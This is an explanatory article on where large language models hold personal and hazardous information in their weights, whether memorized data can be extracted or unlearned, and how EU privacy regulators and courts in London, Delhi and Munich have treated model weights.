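# Where Large Neural Networks Keep Personal and Dangerous Information, and Whether It Can Be Found, Recovered or Removed

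## How a neural network stores what it learns, and what privacy law asks

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It makes each prediction with a neural network, a long series of calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network on trillions of words, many of them copied from the public web. That text contains a lot of personal information, including names, addresses, phone numbers, court cases and old forum posts. The model can reproduce some of this information when a user types the right question.

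An engineer can remove a customer's details from a database by deleting that customer's row, without affecting anyone else's. A trained model has no such rows, and according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), there is no clean way to find a specific training example in a model's numbers and delete it. A developer can instead delete the example from the training dataset and train a new model from scratch, but this is often too expensive for today's largest models.

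European privacy law gives people rights to see, correct and erase information about themselves. Whether a developer can honour those rights for information inside a model depends on how the model stores it.

### Weights and training

Researchers call the adjustable numbers weights, or parameters. One 8-billion-weight model from 2024 takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *How much do language models memorize?* to ask how much of the text could remain in the weights.

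Training usually starts from random weights. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". The software then computes a loss, a number that is larger when the network gave the actual next token a lower probability. In a procedure called gradient descent, the software uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions at once, and repeats the process with more text.

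The input passes through every layer on its way to the output, so the prediction depends on nearly every weight. Training on one sentence about one person can therefore change nearly every weight slightly, and training on the next sentence, about somebody else, mostly changes the same weights again. However, a unit that stays inactive for a given token gets no correction from it, and some large models send each token through only part of the network.

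*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that the whole history of these shifts can be written out for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. The layer's final weights equal its starting weights plus a sum, in which each term is an input the layer received during training multiplied by the error signal that came back. The trained layer contains only the total, however, just as a bank balance does not show the payments behind it.

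### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and they contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading them as a memory that maps keys to values. Leaving out small constant terms, the layer computes

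FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each key k is a list of weights of the same length, and x · k (multiply entry by entry, then add) is large when the input resembles the key. f is a simple function that, in the classic version, turns negative results into zero. Each value v is another list of weights, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the input matches the key. A key, its value and the strength of that match make up one neuron. A feed-forward layer returns a weighted blend of all the entries that match to some degree, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns only the one entry that matches.

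Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 text fragments that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to fragments ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, the token to which a value gave the highest probability was the one that actually followed its key's best-matching fragment in up to 3.5% of cases. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values could not be interpreted this directly, and agreement in the lower layers was close to zero.

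How the entries combine matters more for deletion. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 entries in a layer. In at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every entry in it. The key-value interpretation is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the layer as a kind of retrieval module, with the same formula.

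### Distributed storage and superposition

In distributed storage, a neural network holds one piece of information across many weights, and each weight also helps hold other information. Something similar already happens in the model's vocabulary. Yeong points out in *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models* that a database repeats a shared detail in every record that needs it, whereas a model uses one token, "Coleman", for both the tennis player Coleman Wong and Coleman Street in Singapore.

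Neurons deeper in the network are also shared between facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" for two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a given fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

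One proposed reason for such sharing is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network kept extra features in overlapping directions. Overlap causes what the paper calls interference, in which one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, but this does little harm if features seldom occur together.

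Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and in late 2026 several researchers challenged the idea directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its original evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one 32-billion-weight model have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A companion paper on another model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that most neurons have a single dominant role but some have several. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of packing in the running vector that passes from layer to layer, but not in the feed-forward neurons.

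The dispute does not rule out distributed storage. The "John" neuron has a clear function, but it is used for every fact whose answer is John, so switching it off to remove information about one John would affect information about the others. According to Shone and Dunlap, the neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so a fact can be both readable and spread across neurons.

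### Two facts in two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show what sharing does to deletion. Call the weights W = (w₁, w₂). The model answers a question by multiplying the question's key by the weights, entry by entry, and adding the results. It has to store two facts:

- Fact 1: Anna's house number is 5. The key is k₁ = (1, 0).
- Fact 2: Ben's house number is 3. The key is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

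The keys overlap, as the internal representations of two similar questions might. For Anna's answer to be right, w₁ must equal 5. For Ben's answer to be right, 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × w₂ must equal 3, so w₂ must be 0, and W = (5, 0) is the only solution that gives both correct answers.

Training finds the solution step by step. The weights start at (0, 0), and each step fully corrects one answer by adding a multiple of that question's key. Correcting Ben's answer gives (1.8, 2.4), and correcting Anna's then gives (5, 2.4). This changes Ben's answer to 4.92, so his next correction lowers both weights and makes Anna's answer wrong again. As the corrections alternate, w₂ shrinks from 2.4 to 0.864 to 0.311 and approaches zero. Every correction for Ben changes both weights, although both facts end up stored in w₁.

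Suppose Anna asks for her information to be deleted. Localization, the task of identifying which weights or components hold a given piece of information, looks easy here because w₁ is the only nonzero weight. But setting it to zero gives (0, 0), and the model then outputs 0 for both Anna and Ben, so Ben's fact is lost too.

The proper comparison is with a model that never trained on Anna's record. Training from zero on Ben's fact alone gives (1.8, 2.4). Both weights differ from the original (5, 0), even w₂, which seemed to hold nothing. Deleting "the weight that holds fact 1" therefore does not produce this model. The retrained model still returns a number for Anna, 1.8, which is wrong.

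Training on Anna's fact alone gives the weights (5, 0), the same as training on both facts, so retraining without Ben's record would change nothing. The model answers 3 for Ben even when it has never had his record, and nobody could tell from these weights whether he was in the training data. The weights match because of the numbers chosen for this example, but the problem is general.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information, or no longer shows it. Bogen and colleagues call the first goal removal and the second suppression. A filter that blocks any answer about Anna suppresses her house number but leaves W unchanged at (5, 0).

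A real network is more complicated than the toy example. Its keys have thousands of entries, its values are lists of numbers rather than single answers, and its earlier layers compute the keys, which change throughout training. The starting weights and the order of the data also involve chance, so training without Anna's record could produce many different models. Exact unlearning, the strictest standard, therefore requires the models that unlearning could produce to have the same probability distribution as those that training without the data could produce.

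The toy example also has a large overlap between keys. If Ben's key were (0, 1), training would give (5, 3), and zeroing w₁ would leave (0, 3), exactly the model trained on Ben alone. When keys are at right angles, one fact can be deleted without changing the others, as in a database. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for many directions that are nearly at right angles, so two facts picked at random may interfere very little. Facts about similar people, or about the same person, are more likely to interfere. Only experiments can show how closely real models resemble either case.

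### Memorized texts, facts and inferences

A model can produce a true statement about someone in at least three ways, and deletion would mean something different in each.

A model can memorize a particular training sequence or record, meaning that the model encodes more of that data than it could predict from general patterns. Lemley and Cooper describe memorization as a sharp peak in the model's probabilities. Given the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", for example, Llama 3.1 70B assigns very high probability to each next token of the first *Harry Potter* book. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce memorized training data in its output.

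However, output alone does not prove memorization. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰. The number may have been in the training text, or the model may have calculated it. They therefore measure how much more the trained model can compress a text than a reference model that captures only general patterns. To find the upper limit, they trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any compression must come from memorization. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, an 8-billion-weight model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of its 7 terabytes of training text. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion weights, but the gap is wide enough that most of the text cannot be stored word for word.

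A model may also encode a fact without memorizing any one text. Yeong gives the example of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, who lived at 38 Oxley Road. So many documents mention this, in so many wordings, that a model can give the address in a sentence that appears in none of them. Deleting one of those documents would achieve little, and to delete them all, a developer would first have to find them.

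A model may also infer personal details that were never in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested whether language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of using people. The clues were in the posts given to the model as input, so the weights need not contain any record of the writer, and removing such a record would not prevent the guess.

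### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 4(1) of its 2016 text defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) explains that the EU's Court of Justice interprets this definition broadly, including opinions as well as facts, and details that are neither sensitive nor private. Personal data is still protected after someone has put it on the web.

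Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, whether a person is "identifiable" depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, whether by the organisation that has the data or by anyone else. Cost, time and available technology all count. A set of browsing histories without names can still be personal data if someone could realistically match it to people through their internet addresses. For a model, the legal answer therefore depends partly on how much effort it takes to extract a person's details. Lawyers and regulators disagree on whether a model's weights can be personal data at all.

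Where the GDPR applies, it places duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Four of these duties concern stored information.

- **Accuracy** (Article 5): the controller must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong.
- **Access** (Article 15): people can ask whether a controller is processing data about them, and can obtain a copy.
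- **Correction** (Article 16, under the name "rectification"): people can have inaccurate data put right without undue delay.
- **Erasure** (Article 17, the "right to be forgotten"): people can have their data erased on certain grounds, for instance when they withdraw the consent on which the processing rested. There are exceptions, including some for research and the public interest.

All four are easy to picture for a record. Yeong observes that they rely on a system that keeps each record intact and can retrieve it on request. In the two-weight model, correcting one person's answer can change another's. If Anna's number is really 6, changing w₁ from 5 to 6 corrects her answer but changes Ben's to 3.6. Correcting hers without affecting Ben's requires changing both weights, to (6, −0.75). Accuracy remains a problem even after a perfect deletion, because the model retrained without Anna still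 gives a false house number for her.

Nolte and colleagues cite complaints that invoke these rights against OpenAI, accusing it of failing to keep personal data in ChatGPT accurate and failing to comply with access and correction requests. Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often take Article 17, the right to erasure, to cover trained models as well as training data, though that reading is open to debate. They regard requiring the deletion of an entire model at one person's request as an extreme interpretation, because the model also reflects the data of thousands of other people.

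Hazardous knowledge (information that would help someone cause serious harm) raises the same technical question, because a model stores the details of a weapon in weights it also uses for ordinary chemistry or computing. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide such knowledge rather than remove it.

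## The view that model weights hold no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, who enforces the GDPR in that German city-state, stated this view plainly in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. Its first thesis rests on the claim that "no personal data is stored in LLMs". Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a contrary view in December 2024.

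### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The Hamburg authority begins by noting that a model often processes a name as several tokens. In the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), the name becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments refers to anybody. The "M" also occurs in the abbreviation "LLM", and the "ogen" at the end of "gelogen" occurs in other German words.

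Training then adjusts the weights so that, in some contexts, "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would produce "Mühe" ("effort"). The authority regards this as a pattern in the German language, not information about Mia Müller. It argues that training turns personal details into abstract relationships drawn from the data as a whole, and that a model composes each answer anew instead of looking it up. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the full training data from the weights in the way that the right key completely restores an encrypted text.

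The legal argument depends on the GDPR's definition of personal data as information "relating to" a person. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this definition to internet addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the coded strings that record a web user's advertising preferences. The authority argues that each of these points to a particular person, or to something that belongs to one, whereas tokens and the relationships between them do not. On this view, because the link to a person is missing, it does not matter how much effort someone might put into identifying people.

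The authority still considers how much effort extraction would take, because researchers have made models reproduce training text that included personal details. It argues that a plausible detail in an output may match the training data by coincidence, and that checking usually requires access to the data, which developers rarely publish in full. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but the authority says this covers only the queries, not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Under EU case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. The authority thinks extraction attacks could be ruled out on both grounds.

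On this view, a company does not process personal data merely by storing a model on its server. People cannot demand access to the contents of the weights, or have them corrected or erased. If a company's chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can still use these rights against the company, but only for the system's inputs and outputs. Developers need a legal basis for training on personal data, but if they lack one, their customers may still use the model lawfully. The authority doubts that anything an attacker extracted would be personal data, but it still advises companies to guard against extraction.

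The weak point in this argument is its assumption that a whole contains no personal data if none of its parts do. A phone book contains personal data, although no single letter or digit in it relates to anyone. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by the Swiss law firm Vischer that ends with ten criticisms of the Hamburg paper, gives the example of a scanned CV. The image file contains only numbers, and nobody can read the CV until software turns them into a picture. Vischer also objects that the authority looks at only one level of the network, although a model stores information across many. When the firm asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for Donald Trump's birthday in an ordinary question, with no attack on the model, it reliably gave 14 June 1946. Vischer argues that the date could only have come from the model.

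The two-weight model above has the same property. Neither of its weights (5, 0) refers to Anna or is a record about her. The model outputs her house number only when someone supplies the key that stands for the question about her.

### Who can prompt the model, and with what

Vischer argues that a model can contain personal data for one user and not for another. It reads the Court of Justice's judgments on IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as making this depend on whether the people with access to some information are reasonably likely to have, and use, the means to identify someone from it. For a language model, one of those means is the prompt. The firm compares a model to a vault full of personal data. If nobody with access to the vault has a key, the vault holds no personal data as far as they are concerned.

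On this reasoning, a model contains no personal data for a company whose staff have no reason to ask it about people, but the same weights do contain personal data for the provider of a public chatbot, because the provider must expect questions about public figures.

Vischer adds a second condition, because a model can produce a personal detail that it does not contain. The firm asked GPT-4o for the birthday of the privacy campaigner Max Schrems at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The answers were 9, 14 and 3 October 1987. Vischer infers that the model had stored the month and year but not the day. When the firm asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave 11 October with a relatively high probability, so Vischer concludes that the model contains this date under the longer name. The firm does not say whether the date is correct, and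 a stable answer can be wrong. Under this test, a false association that training accidentally created also counts as personal data in the model.

Under this variant, weights can hold personal data, but whether the law applies depends on facts that an outsider may struggle to prove. In Vischer's account, to assert rights over a model, a person must show that its intended users are likely to ask about them and that the answer does not come from guesswork. Private individuals would find the first point hardest to prove. A chatbot provider could maintain that its model contains nothing about them until somebody shows that users ask about them. The Schrems example also suggests that the result can depend on which form of a name the user types.

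This view is also harder to defend for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot know who will prompt them or why. Vischer accepts that passing on information counts as disclosing personal data even if it is personal data only for the recipient. A developer who publishes weights would therefore have trouble arguing that they hold no personal data because the developer has no interest in the people described.

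### Rare memorization and disclosure as the harm

The American version of the argument focuses less on tokens and more on what a model does in use. Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that regulators who think of a model as "storing" personal data are applying rules made for databases. On this view, a model's weights encode probabilities over sequences of tokens and contain no entries to retrieve.

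Stout uses "memorization" only for output that repeats training text word for word, or nearly so, and reports that it is rare. When tests give recent models the opening of a passage, the models continue it verbatim in roughly 1–4% of cases. They are most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in the training data, so people with a large online presence are more exposed than private individuals, whose details may appear only once.

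Many apparent leaks may also be guesses. A model that outputs "John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago" may have just combined a common name, a common profession and a large city. Stout warns that if the law treated such guesses as leaks of stored data, developers would suppress useful abilities to avoid liability for records the model never disclosed.

The legal half of the brief covers US federal privacy statutes on health care, credit reporting, children's online services, finance and video rental. Each statute regulates how particular kinds of organisation collect, use, protect or disclose information about identifiable people. Stout argues that none of them treats a model's internal numbers as a record. A hospital could break the law by using a chatbot in a way that revealed a patient's details, but a developer would not break it merely because the training data contained some health-related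 text.

Stout argues that even if weights contain memorized personal details, their presence alone does not create liability. This claim is weaker than Hamburg's and easier to defend, but it does not hold in Europe, because Article 4(2) of the GDPR lists storage among the operations that count as processing. If weights do contain personal data, a company that only stores them has duties before any output reaches a user.

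Stout's narrow definition of memorization also excludes cases where a model gives someone's home address in a newly worded sentence, although this harms the person's privacy just as much as verbatim reproduction. Stout acknowledges that verbatim reproduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy risk. The brief also concedes that models memorize addresses and phone numbers disproportionately often, which are the details people tend to want removed.

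### How much the weights can hold

A model's size seems to support the view, since its weights are far too small to hold most of its training text. The limit that Morris and colleagues measured, about 3.6 bits per weight, makes it possible to work out how little room that leaves for each token. (One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question.) For a model with 8 billion weights and a training text of 15 trillion tokens:

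- 8 billion weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits in total
- 29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

On average, the model could store one yes-or-no answer for every 520 tokens, or roughly a page of text. That is too little to reconstruct the page, so the model cannot contain a full copy of its training data.

However, an average does not show how the capacity is divided. A ten-digit phone number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so recording one takes at most log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits. That is about the capacity of nine weights, though the information would probably be spread thinly over many more. A million phone numbers would need about 33 million bits, or roughly 0.1% of the total. Linking each number to the right name would take more capacity, and most of the capacity must go to other things, but there is clearly enough to store a million numbers with their names.

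Training also divides the capacity unevenly. If a passage appears a thousand times in the data, training adjusts the weights toward it a thousand times, while a passage that appears once may leave almost no trace. This fits Stout's report that repetition is the most reliable predictor of memorization.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on part of Stout's explanation for phone numbers. The brief groups them with boilerplate as highly predictable text with few plausible continuations. The words around a phone number may be predictable ("Contact me at"), but the digits mostly are not. Phone numbers, birthdays and street addresses take little space to store because they are short, so a model that has lost nearly all of its training text could still hold many personal details.

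### Copyright rulings in London and Delhi

Two court rulings point toward the view that weights store no copies of training data. Both are about copyright.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). Its remaining claim, secondary infringement, required Getty to show that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The High Court in London rejected that claim on 4 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a reproduction of the work. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement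 and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes the judge's finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The judge described them as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training, and considered it irrelevant that the developer had copied the photographs in the process.

The High Court allowed Getty to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing at the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. If Getty won on that point, the court could still leave in place the finding about what the weights contain.

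The Delhi High Court's ruling on OpenAI supports this view less than its outcome suggests, because the storage at issue was OpenAI's copying of articles for training, not anything inside the weights. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles in ChatGPT, and the court refused a temporary injunction on 24 July 2026. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that the court treated even temporary electronic storage as reproduction, but provisionally found that an exception for "fair dealing" covered it.

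ANI also complained about ChatGPT's answers. Kaur (2026), in *ANI v. OpenAI*, reports that the 14 articles ANI relied on were published after the models' training data ended, so the court thought it more likely that ChatGPT had fetched them from the web when users asked. The judge accepted that models generally learn statistical patterns, but also that they can memorize text verbatim when data is "sparse or unique", and that reproducing such text would infringe copyright. The court left the question of memorization for trial. ANI has appealed against the refusal, and the next hearing is set for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

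Courts have reached different conclusions on copyright. A Munich court found reproducible song lyrics in a model's weights at almost the same time as the London judgment. In any case, copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts, such as a birthday or a phone number. A model could hold many such facts without infringing copyright, and the GDPR would still apply if they related to identifiable people.

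## The view that whatever can be extracted is stored

On the opposing view, a model contains a piece of information if someone can extract it from the weights, even if training has scattered it widely and no single weight refers to anybody. Europe's data protection regulators adopted a version of this view for personal data in December 2024, and a Munich court adopted one for song lyrics in November 2025.

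### The regulators' test for an anonymous model

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

The EDPB accepts much of the technical description the Hamburg authority relied on. It agrees that a model usually has no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. But it concludes that training data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters, as mathematical objects that look different from the original data but retain its information. Information can relate to a person even in a format that only a machine can read. The EDPB's test is whether anyone could recover that information by means they are reasonably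 likely to use.

Some models can never pass, such as one that a developer has tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it. For models with no such purpose, regulators must decide case by case. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
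- that someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Anyone with a copy of the weights can extract information from them directly, while most chatbot users can only send queries. A filter on a chatbot's answers may reduce the risk from queries, but it does not protect against someone who has the weights.

The concluding test in the EDPB's opinion requires only that the likelihood of extracting personal data be insignificant, although in one passage the EDPB asks for evidence that such data "cannot be extracted" with reasonable means. Nolte and colleagues go further than the text when they interpret it as requiring that extraction be impossible and as implying that most models are personal data. The EDPB does not estimate how many models would fail its test.

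### What a developer has to prove

The GDPR's accountability principle puts the burden of proof on the controller. The EDPB says a regulator may find a developer in breach of this principle if, after reviewing the developer's documents, it cannot confirm that effective measures made the model anonymous. The person whose data is at stake does not have to prove anything first, whereas in Vischer's account that person had to show that users were likely to ask about them.

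Regulators can consider evidence such as how the developer chose its sources and whether it filtered out personal data before training. They can also ask about training methods that limit memorization, especially differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training. The EDPB also expects results from simulated attacks, including membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data.

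The list includes the ratio of training data to parameters, which is the basis of the argument that a model is too small to store its training text. The EDPB treats this ratio as one of many pieces of evidence, none conclusive. Testing a model against well-known attacks shows only whether it resists those attacks. Regulators may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

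Developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. According to the EDPB, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data.

### Isolation, linkage and inference

The EDPB returned to the subject in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which update regulators' advice from 2014. The text of 7 July 2026 is a draft for public consultation, not a final version. It covers data of all kinds and sets three criteria:

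- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data with information about the same person from another source.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data.

Data is anonymous if it meets all three criteria. If it fails one, it needs further analysis and may still be anonymous.

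The guidelines also weaken Denmark's comparison between a model and a statistical report, because even totals can reveal something about one person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes its engineers' combined pay of €550,000. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. The sixth engineer's salary appears in neither document, but subtracting the second total from the first gives €70,000.

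Inference is the most relevant criterion for a language model, which has no rows to isolate. The EDPB notes that a user can prompt an AI model with some details about a person to elicit new ones. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must depend on the data in question, not on general knowledge. For example, someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but that does not make the statement personal data about Connor.

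The guidelines suggest a way to check whether an inference depends on someone's data. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without anything about that person, and A the process that produces the supposedly anonymous result. If A(D) and A(D′) support the inference equally well, the inference does not come from the person's data. For a language model, A is training, so exact unlearning depends on this same comparison.

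The two-weight model's correct answer for Anna depends on her data, because it changes from 5 to 1.8 without her record. Its answer for Ben is 3 with or without his record, so by this test it does not come from his data.

The comparison corrects a weakness in the view that whatever can be extracted is stored. A model may correctly guess a Reddit user's income from their posts, but if a model trained without any data about that user would guess equally well, the weights need not contain anything about them. But retraining a large model to check one person's data is rarely affordable. When neither this comparison nor tracing the inference is possible, the guidelines' fallback is to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the wider population.

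Another example in the guidelines gives the Hamburg authority some support. Someone uses a dataset to infer the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation, but only one of the answers is reliable and there is no way to tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a violation. Similarly, a model that produces a thousand plausible phone numbers reveals little if one is real and nobody can tell which. But if a technique reliably identifies even one person, the dataset as a whole is not anonymous.

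### The same weights in different hands

The guidelines take their relative approach to personal data from the Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and anonymous for one that cannot. The SRB still had to tell the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments, because it could identify those people when it collected the data.

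Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records in which codes replace the names, and the model memorizes the line "Patient 4471 has epilepsy". The hospital has the list that matches codes to names, so for the hospital the weights contain personal data. It then sends the weights to an independent research institute. If the institute cannot get the list and has no other realistic way to identify patient 4471, the line is anonymous for the institute, even though the weights are identical.

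If the model had memorized "Maria Keller has epilepsy" instead, the institute could type her name and would not need a list. The relative approach therefore helps least with the models most people use, because their training text from the web is full of real names.

The EDPB places other limits on the approach. If the institute is likely to pass the file to someone who could identify the patients, the data becomes personal for the institute too. The same reasoning applies to developers who publish their weights. A company that only runs a model on the hospital's behalf must treat the data as the hospital would.

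The guidelines also caution against relying on a lack of motivation to identify someone, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident. This makes it harder to defend Vischer's argument that a model contains no personal data for a company whose staff have no reason to ask about people.

Hamburg's argument that extraction attacks are illegal is also weaker here. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but not when there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will break it. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, so a developer cannot make a model anonymous just by forbidding extraction in its terms of use. Anonymous data also becomes personal again if better techniques make identification likely, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make such techniques cheaper.

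### An experiment on GPT-J

Nolte and colleagues argue that some language models are themselves personal data. Like Vischer, they point out that an image file can be personal data although it contains only numbers. They reject the comparison between a model and a statistical report because a user can query a model with someone's name. They respond to the objection that a model's answers are often wrong by noting that a blurred picture or a partly incorrect detail may still identify someone.

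They add an experiment on GPT-J 6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights. Given the words "The last name of the president of the USA is", the model continued with "Trump". They then used MEMIT, a tool that alters selected weights to replace one fact with another, to change the answer to "Macron". The edited model gave "Macron" for the same words, and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower did not change. But it still answered "Trump" when they asked about the US president in a different way.

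Nolte and colleagues conclude that the model stores personal data and that people can edit it. The prompt did not contain the name, so the model must have supplied it. However, the experiment tested only one fact about one very famous person. A successful edit also shows only that a tool can write a new answer into the weights, not that the old answer was in the weights it changed. The model could still produce "Trump" by another route after the edit, which is better evidence that it stored the name. This also means that changing the answer to one question may not delete a name from the model.

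If weights are personal data, anyone who uploads or downloads a model needs a legal basis for doing so. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult for researchers and companies, but they argue that a law can apply even when it is hard to comply with.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions. On 11 November 2025 the court largely agreed. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court ruled that copyright law does not permit storing the lyrics in a model's parameters or reproducing them in its answers.

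EU copyright law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". The Munich court held that a model can fix a text in its weights even if only as probabilities. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in the model and in outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Filtering the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers would therefore satisfy only the part of the order that covers outputs.

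The court also refused to apply the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. According to a German summary by PwC, the exception assumes that merely analysing information does not harm the author's interest in exploiting a work, but the court found that a lasting copy inside a model does.

In the summer of 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found several infringements of six musical works, one of them a copy memorized in the model. According to Conventus Law, GEMA's evidence came from prompts that contained only the lyrics, the title and a style tag, with nothing about the melody, harmony or rhythm. If a song came back with its original tune, the tune could not have come from the prompt.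 Because the originals could be extracted, the court held that the model had copied them. On that reasoning, GEMA did not need to show which weights held which song.

The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, both of which discard detail to save space. A JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and records how strongly each of 64 wave patterns is present in each block. Changing one of these numbers usually alters the whole block, because none of them stands for a single pixel. The comparison therefore supports the court's finding that scattered information can be a copy. It doesn't help with removing a copy from a model, because a model uses the same weights for everything it has learned, while the numbers in a JPEG all belong to one picture.

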